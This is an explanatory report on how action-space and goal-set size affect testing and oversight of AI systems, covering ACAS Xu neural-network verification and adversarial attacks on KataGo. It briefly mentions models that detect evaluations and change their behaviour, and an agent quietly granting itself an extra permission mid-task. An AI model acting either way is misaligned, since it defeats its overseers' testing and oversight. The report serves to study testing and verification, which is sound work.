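# How the size of a system's action space and goal set affects predictability, testing and oversight

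## What action spaces and goal sets are, and what testing can show

The action space of an automated system is the set of actions it can take. Its goal set is the set of objectives it may pursue, including the ones its users give it and any subgoals it forms. Both matter to people who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) because it seems obvious that a system with few possible actions and one goal should be easier to predict, test and supervise than a system with many of both.

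A self-driving car can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, and its goal is to get somebody to an address without a crash. An engineer who wants to know what could go wrong starts from that short list of outputs. A software planner, by contrast, might have a web browser, a company's email account, access to its bank and the instruction to increase sales. Its next thousand steps might include running a discount campaign or buying a rival's customer list, and nobody could write down all the possibilities beforehand.

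Researchers have made versions of this claim. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, list a restricted range of behaviour as one feature that can make a system easier to scrutinise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest that periodic review may be enough for agents with very little autonomy, whose actions are "predictable and tightly constrained within narrow parameters".

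The size of a system's action space has some bearing on how hard the system is to test, but it doesn't explain why driving is hard to test. A self-driving car has few controls, yet the street in front of it can hold a dropped mattress, a funeral procession or a child in a dinosaur costume.

### Actions, goals and surroundings

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. In this report, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without step-by-step instruction. OpenAI's introductory guide *Key Concepts in RL* defines the environment as the world the agent acts in, which changes when the agent acts and may also change on its own.

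Some action spaces are discrete, as in Go or an Atari game, where the player has a finite number of moves. Others are continuous, as with a robot, where an action is a list of real numbers. Steering is also continuous, so a car's action space contains infinitely many actions. People who call it small mean that it has few dimensions and that neighbouring actions, such as steering by two degrees or by two and a half, mostly have similar effects.

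A trajectory is a whole run: a state, an action, the next state, the next action, and so on to the end. OpenAI gives the probability of a trajectory τ as

P(τ | π) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ₜ [ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states and π is the policy, the agent's rule for picking an action aₜ in a state sₜ. The useful thing about the formula is that it keeps the system and its surroundings in separate factors. The π terms belong to the agent, and the P terms describe how the world responds. Shrinking the action space limits what can appear in the π terms. It does nothing directly about how many ways the world can respond, and a person trying to forecast the whole run needs both.

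The action space of an agent built on a language model depends on its tools, which are functions it can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study of 177,436 published tools, separates narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools that open an unconstrained environment, such as a web browser or a tool for running arbitrary code. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the login details, or a code-execution tool with the right access tokens. Counting tools is therefore a poor way to measure an action space, because an agent with forty narrow tools may be able to do less than an agent with one browser.

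Stein also distinguishes the action space from autonomy and goal complexity, which are easily confused with it. Autonomy is roughly how far the agent gets without someone prompting it, and it depends on configuration. Alexa and Siri seek the user's input at most steps, while a coding agent such as Claude Code can take many steps from a single prompt. Goal complexity is the ability to break a high-level objective into parts and keep working at it, and it depends on the underlying model and its memory. A developer can change either property without changing the agent's tools. Goal complexity also differs from the size of the goal set. A system can have one goal that takes a great deal of planning, such as winning a game of Go, or hundreds that take almost none, such as turning on a lamp or playing jazz.

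A system can have a small action space but a broad goal set or a complex environment. A text-only chatbot can only produce text, but it does so for whatever purpose its users have. A program that trades a single share on a single exchange has a couple of actions and one goal, but its environment includes every other trader.

Even a tiny action space doesn't make behaviour predictable by itself. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) describe a toy grid on which an agent can move in four directions and has to reach a goal square without falling into a pit. They compare two agents with the same four moves, one that wanders at random and one that walks straight to the goal. They define an agent's control as Hmax − H, where H is the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the states the agent is likely to visit and Hmax is the largest entropy possible. They expect control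 to be very low for the wanderer and high for the direct walker. An observer can predict the direct walker because it is good at reaching a goal that the observer knows.

They also think that safety guarantees take longer to build for a more general system, but that a system that handles every easy task is in one respect easier to anticipate than a specialist with odd gaps, such as a grid agent that succeeds only when the goal lies in the upper half. The support for this is limited, because theirs is a position paper with a toy example, and they use "generality" to mean evenness across levels of difficulty rather than range of subjects. It is still a sensible exception to the opening claim.

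### How four systems compare

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer a more detailed set of distinctions. They describe agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. They adapted its levels from the scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for driving automation.
- Efficacy is the ability to perceive the environment and have an effect on it. It combines how much the agent can change with where it acts: in a simulation, in the world by way of human intermediaries (a "mediated" environment), or in the physical world directly.
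- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the agent pursues in a fairly direct manner (GC.1), through many subgoals that it has to balance and sequence (GC.4), to goals that it generates for itself without limit (GC.5).
- Generality runs from one speciality (G.1), through a closely related set of tasks (G.2) and several different domains (G.3), to every human cognitive task (G.5).

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the action space under efficacy rather than giving it its own scale, and a "limited suite of actions" is one reason for a low efficacy score. They then rate four systems: the Go program AlphaGo, the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control, and a Waymo self-driving car.

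| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

The car is narrow, in that it only drives, but the last column shows that it isn't simple. It ties with the tool-using language model on goal complexity, rates above it on autonomy and efficacy, and falls below it only on generality, by one level. It rates GC.4 because driving involves planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules while trading off safety, speed and the passengers' comfort. A middling degree of influence earns E.3 in a mediated environment and E.4 in a physical one, so the car's higher efficacy rating seems to come from where it acts rather than from having more actions available.

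These ratings are the judgements of two researchers, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who say the dimensions still need proper measures. The ratings describe particular models, a chatbot from 2022 and a language model from 2024. The researchers stress that a system's profile changes when its developer adds tools, memory or better reasoning, so the Claude column is no guide to the agents of 2026.

Their remarks on oversight link different difficulties to different dimensions. The comment about predictable, tightly constrained actions concerns low autonomy. Goal complexity makes it harder to check whether a system is doing the right thing. An evaluator can compare a document summariser's output with summaries that people wrote, but may have no direct way to judge a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality leads to surprises when a system is used in unanticipated settings. If this is right, the car should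 be about as hard to verify as the language model in terms of goal complexity, and somewhat easier in terms of generality.

### Counting sequences

The simplest argument for the opening claim is arithmetic. If a system picks one of b actions at each of n steps, there are bⁿ possible sequences. Five actions over ten steps give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. A simulator that runs a thousand sequences a second can test them all in under three hours, so exhaustive testing (checking every possible case) is practical. An agent with two hundred tools has 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible sequences over ten steps, and testing them all would take about three billion years even at a million sequences a second. Counting the different inputs the agent can give each tool, such as the text of an email, would make the number larger still.

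Some tests give agents far more than two hundred tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a test environment for agents, contains more than 18,000. The UK AI Security Institute describes an exercise that tested agents for data leaks and fraud with about 1,500 tasks and about 1,200 tools. There are about 6 × 10³⁰ possible ten-step sequences over 1,200 tools, so 1,500 tasks sample only a minute fraction of them.

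A small action space can still produce a very large number of sequences, though, because the number depends on how many steps the system takes as well as how many actions it can choose from. Five actions over 33 steps also give about 10²³ sequences. This count leaves out the environment's responses. If each action can lead to any of ten responses, the five-action system has 50¹⁰ trajectories over ten steps, or about 10¹⁷.

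If a policy is deterministic, meaning it always picks the same action in the same circumstances, a tester has to cover the possible histories of inputs rather than the possible action sequences, most of which will never occur. With ten possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 10¹⁰ such histories, whether the system has five actions or two hundred. In practice, more tools usually do make testing harder, but this is because a tool like a browser opens up an environment with far more varied observations.

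### Testing without trying everything

Programmers have long shipped software with more possible inputs than anyone could test. This is workable partly because the software handles many inputs in the same way. An equivalence class is a group of cases that the tester expects the software to handle alike, so the tester can try one case instead of all of them.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a bug that appears only when altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2. Altitude and volume can each take infinitely many values, but for this bug the values of each fall into two equivalence classes, so four tests can cover every combination. The tester has to draw the line at 2.2, or be lucky enough to pick values on both sides of it. Choosing equivalence classes means guessing how the system works inside, and tests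 based on a wrong guess can miss the bug.

The same bug shows why it isn't enough to try each value once. A tester could run altitude 0 with volume 5, then altitude 300 with volume 1, and so touch every class and still miss the fault. Pairwise testing closes this gap by requiring every combination of two values to appear in at least one test. Take five parameters, a to e, each of them 0 or 1, an example that NIST also uses. Trying everything takes 2⁵ = 32 tests. There are ten pairs of parameters with four settings each, so 40 pair settings in all, and a single test covers ten of them at once. Six tests are enough:

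| Test | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two columns contain 00, 01, 10 and 11. But no row has a, d and e all equal to 1, so the tests would miss a bug that needs those three together. To catch such bugs, testers can cover every combination of three or more values. For n parameters with v values each, the number of tests needed to cover all combinations of t values grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. Adding values to each parameter therefore increases the number of tests much faster than adding parameters does. NIST advises keeping to fewer than about ten values per parameter but sees no difficulty in hundreds of parameters.

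Whether this is good enough depends on how many conditions a typical fault needs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) plotted this for medical devices, a browser, a web server and a NASA database. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value triggered roughly 40% of the web server's failures, a pair of values triggered another 30%, and combinations of three or fewer accounted for almost 90% in total. NIST reports several studies in which testing all combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", adding "within reason!".

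In the earlier count, each of the ten steps can be treated as a parameter and the tool used there as its value. Covering every pair of tools at every two steps then takes at least 200² = 40,000 tests, far fewer than 10²³. The system with five actions needs at least 25. Covering every combination of tools at every four steps takes at least 1.6 billion tests for the larger system and at least 625 for the smaller one, so the small action space still needs far fewer tests.

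The method assumes that the tester sets the parameters, but with an agent, the tester sets the task and the environment, and the agent picks the tools. NIST's evidence also comes from conventional software, whose parameters testers can list. It doesn't show that a language model's failures depend on at most six features of its prompt.

When nobody can list the parameters, testers can still run the system many times and count failures. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings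 of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug regulation, for side effects that no trial participant had. A thousand runs without a failure bound the failure rate at about 0.3%, and lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million such runs.

Neither the number of actions nor the number of goals appears anywhere in that formula. A thousand clean runs put the same ceiling on a controller with five actions as on an agent with 200 tools, which is why the sequence count can't settle by itself whether a system is testable. (The ceiling may not be very comforting. A system that runs a million times a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test.)

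A system's action space and goal set affect whether the assumptions behind the bound hold. The trials have to be independent, and a thousand runs made up of twenty variations on each of fifty tasks may count as closer to fifty independent trials, which gives a bound of 6%. The trials also have to resemble real use. For a product with one purpose, a tester can record a month of use and draw cases from it. It's much less clear what a representative sample would be for a system that takes on whatever tasks its users think of. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release, also reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and alter their behaviour accordingly.

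Testing also depends on somebody noticing the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any "zero events" result how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. It is easy to notice when a car hits a bollard, but if an agent gives itself an extra permission at step 40 of 60 and then finishes the job, the run looks like a success to anyone who checks only the result.

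### Predicting actions and predicting outcomes

That last case depends on the distinction between predicting a system's actions (action-level prediction) and predicting their result (outcome-level prediction). In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive at the airport because he knows the friend's goal and trusts the friend's competence. He can't infer from this whether the friend will run a red light on the way.

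## Aircraft collision avoidance with a handful of advisories

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few tasks for which researchers have tried to predict both what a system will do in each situation and how the situation will end. Much of their work concerns ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, a family of systems meant to replace the one that large airliners carry. ACAS Xu has five possible outputs and one main purpose, which is to keep its own aircraft (the "ownship") away from an intruder. It should therefore be easy to verify if a small action space and goal set make verification easy.

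### A policy that fits in a table

ACAS Xu works from seven variables:

- the distance to the intruder
- the intruder's bearing, relative to the ownship's heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the ownship's
- the ownship's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

It uses these to pick one of five advisories. Four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The fifth, "clear of conflict", places no restriction on how the aircraft flies. The advisories are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

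The designers calculated the scores of the advisories in advance and stored them in a table. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, give the grid for an early prototype of the version for small drones. It has 20 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, 6 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 10 times and 5 previous advisories:

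20 × 41 × 41 × 6 × 12 × 10 × 5 = 121,032,000 states

The table holds a score for each of five advisories in each state, about 605 million numbers in all, and takes up roughly 2 gigabytes. A program that checked a thousand states a second could check them all in about 34 hours. Most of the table's size comes from the variables that describe the encounter. Doubling the number of advisories would double the number of states, because the previous advisory is one of the variables, while doubling the resolution of the distance, the two angles and the two speeds would multiply it by 32.

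The two-gigabyte table may be too large for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. ACAS Xu has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. The networks don't reproduce the table exactly. Those that Irfan and colleagues trained for the small-drone prototype, for example, chose the correct advisory in 94.4% of states. A network also produces an output for every point between the table's entries, and there are too many of these points to test individually. Checking them all requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range.

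### Proving a property with Reluplex

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a method that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tried it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units.

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. (The name for this is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.) So a unit is either on or off, and if somebody fixed all 300 units as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. Unfortunately, 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids going through them all:

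1. Write the network as equations, with one variable for each unit's sum and another for its output.
2. Add the range of inputs to cover and the *negation* of the property. To prove that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, ask for an input of that kind for which "clear of conflict" gets the best score.
3. Start from values that break some of these constraints and repair them one at a time. A unit's sum and its output may disagree for a while.
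4. If a unit keeps needing repair (five times, in the 2017 program), split the problem into one case where the unit is on and one where it is off.
5. If some set of values satisfies everything, it is a counterexample, a specific encounter in which the network breaks the property. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no such encounter exists and the property holds.

Katz and colleagues work through a small example, checking whether a network can output 0.5 when its input x is between 0 and 1. The network has two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The search starts with every value at zero and then raises the output to 0.5. To match, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5, then that unit's input, and then x itself. The second unit's input falls to −0.5, so its output stays at zero and all the constraints hold. The search has found a solution at x = 0.5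 without splitting any unit into active and inactive cases. On the real networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

The researchers tested ten properties, some on nearly all of the networks and some on only one. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, slow intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
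| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Never "clear of conflict" with the intruder directly ahead | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. The same, for a different set of such encounters | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. "Strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
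| 7. Never a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues also proved the remaining three properties on one network each. These results are slightly weaker than proofs on paper, because the program used rounded arithmetic. It checked that rounding errors stayed small, but they say this doesn't guarantee that the answers are right.

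The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate, and the researchers planned to retrain it. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but someone judged those failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The proof procedure worked as intended, but a person still had to decide whether the property was worth having. Property 1 only puts a ceiling on one advisory's score, which doesn't by itself determine the system's choice, because the system issues whichever advisory has the lowest score.

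Katz and colleagues also prove that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the hidden units and the size of the input range rather than from the number of advisories. To show that a network always gives one particular advisory in some region, a tester runs a separate search for each rival advisory that might beat it. A system with five advisories needs four searches, and one with two hundred needs 199. The work grows linearly with the number of advisories, while each additional hidden unit can double it.

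Later tools are much faster on the same networks. Wang, Pei and colleagues' *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* describes one that calculates bounds on the output for whole ranges of inputs instead of searching for single points. In its toy example, x lies between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. One unit computes 2x + 3y, another computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The two units range from 11 to 27 and from 5 to 11, so subtracting the ranges gives 0 to 22, which is too loose to prove that the output stays below 20. If the program keeps the formulas, the output simplifies to x + 2y, which ranges only from 6 to 16. If the bounds are still too loose, the program cuts the input range in half and tries each half.

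This method was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, and it took under four hours to prove a property that Reluplex had not resolved after more than five days. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the tools that finished took between about one second and two minutes on a dozen or so ACAS Xu queries. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the benchmark, applying properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks.

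### Nine advisories and 3,957 counterexamples

Checking only ten hand-picked properties leaves most of a system's behaviour unexamined. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) tried to define in general what makes an advisory dangerous, and then look for every case. They studied VerticalCAS, a much simplified system they built, loosely based on an early prototype for airliners. It has nine advisories for pilots on climbing or descending, from "do not climb" to "strengthen descend to at least 2500 ft/min".

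An advisory is "safeable" if, after the aircraft has followed it for one second, the strongest available follow-up can still prevent a collision. The definition looks only one second ahead because the system can then issue a different advisory, so an advisory that would cause a collision if followed to the end isn't necessarily dangerous. A network fails wherever it outputs an unsafeable advisory although a safeable one exists. If it never does this, and the encounter starts from a safeable position, there will be no collision.

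Reluplex needs regions with straight edges, so the researchers replaced the curved boundaries with straight segments and cut the dangerous regions into slices. This gave 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads. The search found 3,957 counterexamples. The paper gives this as 9.14% of all queries, but the correct figure is 9.41%, so two digits were probably swapped. This percentage is a poor guide to how often real flights would go wrong, because the researchers only searched regions where some advisory would be dangerous.

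About two-thirds of the counterexamples (2,605) were cases where the network advised "clear of conflict" when a different advisory was needed. Some of these were plainly bad, including one in which a collision was imminent. Others resulted from the definition. In some places, the region where climbing is dangerous touches the region where descending is dangerous at a single point, and a network could pass only by switching between the two advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues accept that this is too strict and suggest testing only where at least two advisories are safeable.

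VerticalCAS is narrower than almost any program people use every day, but its networks still gave thousands of bad advisories. Its narrowness let the researchers find these overnight, along with the altitude, climb rates and timing of each. Because the system has one main goal and nine actions, they could also define when each action stops being recoverable.

### One advisory and a whole encounter

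Each of these proofs covers a single decision. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues call this open-loop verification in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. It can show that the network commands a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the next advisory won't undo it. Closed-loop verification covers the network and the motion of both aircraft, second by second, until the encounter ends. In the trajectory formula from the previous section, open-loop proofs constrain only the agent's π terms, while a closed-loop proof also needs the P terms for the agent's surroundings.

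A network can do badly on single decisions and still avoid collisions. Irfan and colleagues first checked whether small changes in the input could change the advisory in regions where it should stay the same. For most of their networks this hardly ever happened, but one was stable in only 67% of the volume they sampled. They then divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million cells. For each cell the intruder could be in, they used a verification tool to find which advisories the network might give, then calculated where the aircraft could be a second later. In every remaining possibility, the aircraft were at least 1,000 feet apart when they lost vertical separation. Presumably, most of the wrong advisories did no harm because a better one soon followed.

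Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that the same 45 networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved many properties could still fail to prevent collisions. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each one, calculating where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and whether the network would have given the advisory that led there. If they could repeat this step until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on, then the system had failed to prevent that collision. To keep the search finite, they rounded the network's inputs, which in effect turned the network back into a large lookup table. They then replayed each collision on the original network to check that the rounding hadn't caused it.

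Finding a collision usually took less than a minute. In one, a faster aircraft is catching up with the ownship, which is already moving out of the way, and the network turns the ownship back into the faster aircraft's path. In another, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the end. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

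For another collision, they suggest either a longer range or a sixth advisory, "do not turn", because "clear of conflict" allows the ownship to turn into danger. If they are right, a slightly larger action space would make the system safer.

Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in earlier evaluations of the system. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so a tester who ran a single batch would have had about a 93% chance of seeing none. From a batch with no collisions, the tester could use the rule of three to conclude, correctly, that the collision rate was below two in a million. But that rate is an average over random encounters, and an intruder on certain courses would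 hit the ownship every time.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, by contrast, proved all ten of their closed-loop test cases safe, using the same family of networks. The two results are compatible because the ten cases cover only limited areas around chosen encounters, and the researchers don't claim to have covered everything. Both aircraft stay at the same altitude and at constant speed, so the cases involve only 5 of the 45 networks. Bak and Tran also proved the version with rounded inputs safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes, but at 964 feet per second they found another collision. The small set of advisories hadn't been enough to guarantee safety, but limiting the speeds as well made the environment small enough for a proof.

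By 2023, the full problem was still too hard for general tools. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) judged that verifying the closed loop over the whole range of speeds, positions and headings was "currently out of reach". Rounding the inputs scales better, but it changes the controller, and they doubt it would work for controllers with many more inputs.

### Sensors, pilots and other aircraft

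Bak and Tran gave the system every advantage. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. A safety proof that relies on these assumptions can fail quickly when someone relaxes them. Irfan and colleagues had assumed exact turns and fixed speeds of 186 and 142 feet per second. When they allowed turn rates to be off by 0.1 degrees per second, the separation they could prove fell from 1,000 feet to 819. At 0.2 degrees per second it fell to 475, which is under the 500-foot limit. That doesn't mean the aircraft would collide, because the method overestimates where they can go, but the proof is gone. (The original table did worse than the networks, and its proof failed at 0.1.)

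Sheikhi and Bak list harder variants for other researchers to try, such as position errors of 100 feet and a delay of up to a quarter of a second before the aircraft responds. The delay matters because the versions meant for pilots only give advice, which a pilot may be slow to follow. Julian and colleagues left slow pilots to future work. An intruder that turns is even harder to handle. If it is faster than the ownship and keeps turning towards it, no choice among the five advisories will prevent a collision.

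These proofs also involve only one intruder. On the small-drone grid, a second intruder would add its own distance, bearing, heading, speed and vertical time, which would multiply the number of states by 20 × 41 × 41 × 12 × 10, or about four million. The table would have around 5 × 10¹⁴ states, and the 34-hour check would take about 15,000 years, even though the system would still have five advisories and the same purpose.

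Certification is harder for the networks than for the table. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that a neural network can't be certified for use on aircraft unless someone can exhaustively verify that it is safe. Katz and colleagues describe the networks as a potential replacement for the table, so Bak and Tran found their collisions in a prototype, although Wang and colleagues write as though ACAS Xu already ran on neural networks. When Irfan and colleagues wrote their paper, engineers had flight-tested the table version of the small-drone system but had only planned flight tests of the network version. The official table was by then available from the standards organisations ASTM and RTCA.

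## Go programs with one goal and a few hundred moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and both can see the whole board. A player has at most 362 choices on each turn, one for every point and one for passing. The rules never change, and the program's only goal is to win. Go also has none of the noisy sensors, slow pilots or swerving intruders that made the aircraft proofs fragile. If a small action space and a single goal were enough to make a system predictable, a Go program should be very predictable.

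Go has an enormous number of positions. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². Most of these are illegal, because every group of connected stones needs at least one "liberty", an empty point next to it. John Tromp's exact count of the legal positions, which MathWorld dates to 20 January 2016, is about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰. *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), a forum post, quotes all 171 digits. Tromp (2016) used an algorithm that counts positions without listing them. Checking them at a billion a second would take more than 10¹⁵³ years, whereas the table for small drones had only 121 million states. A Go program therefore has to generalise from the positions in its training to new ones.

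### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which AlphaGo won. Someone who knew the program's goal and had seen it win the first game could reasonably have expected it to win the second without foreseeing move 37.

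That forecast depended on knowing how strong AlphaGo was, and before the match hardly anyone did. Google says the final score, 4–1, surprised its own people too. The forecast would also have failed in the fourth game, when Lee's 78th move led to AlphaGo's only loss. Google rated that move as unlikely as move 37. DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, told reporters that the loss would help his team identify weaknesses, according to Fortune (2016).

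Something similar happened in July 2026, when the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, was given a two-stone head start in three games against KataGo, the strongest Go program. In the first game, KataGo's second move was one humans seldom play. Shin thought it might have been a small mistake, but said it made a month of preparation useless, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost that game and won the next two. Afterwards he told The Korea Times, in *Humans strike back* (2026), that the program's weakness seemed to be that it was "too perfect" and took no desperate risks when behind.

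### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Before each move, the program can also search possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches, and more visits generally mean stronger play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program specifically to beat KataGo. This attacker could make only legal moves. It could feed positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but it had no access to the network's internal weights. The training went like this:

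1. Start with a random network, which loses almost every game.
2. Play it against a frozen copy of an early version of KataGo. Train it only on its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
3. When the attacker looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually let KataGo search more as well.

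The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and under the rules KataGo was using, it got no points for areas that still had enemy stones in them. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

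The researchers repeated the whole procedure against the patched KataGo. The second attacker used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and it found a much more serious weakness.

| KataGo's search per move | Version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
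| 1 million visits | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Original | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More searching helps, but it isn't a practical defence because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs, and even novices could beat it when the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Anyone who predicted results from the players' general strength would have got nearly all of the attacker's games against KataGo wrong.

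One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Shin, playing ordinary Go, took a two-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat the programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

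### Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones

A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join up into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many opportunities to save its stones and doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on it would learn of the problem too late to do anything.

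KataGo's developer offers an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later research on the weakness. Rings are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so it has little data on them. They also come in a vast number of kinds, which differ in the size of the ring, the number of liberties and the state of the group inside. What the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings, even to some that humans find simple.

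Wang and colleagues found signs of this inside the network. They compared two positions that differed only by the stone that completed the ring. The network's activity was fairly similar in both through the 25th layer, but a few channels differed sharply at the 26th. Extra training on rings changed the same channels.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was already forming. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

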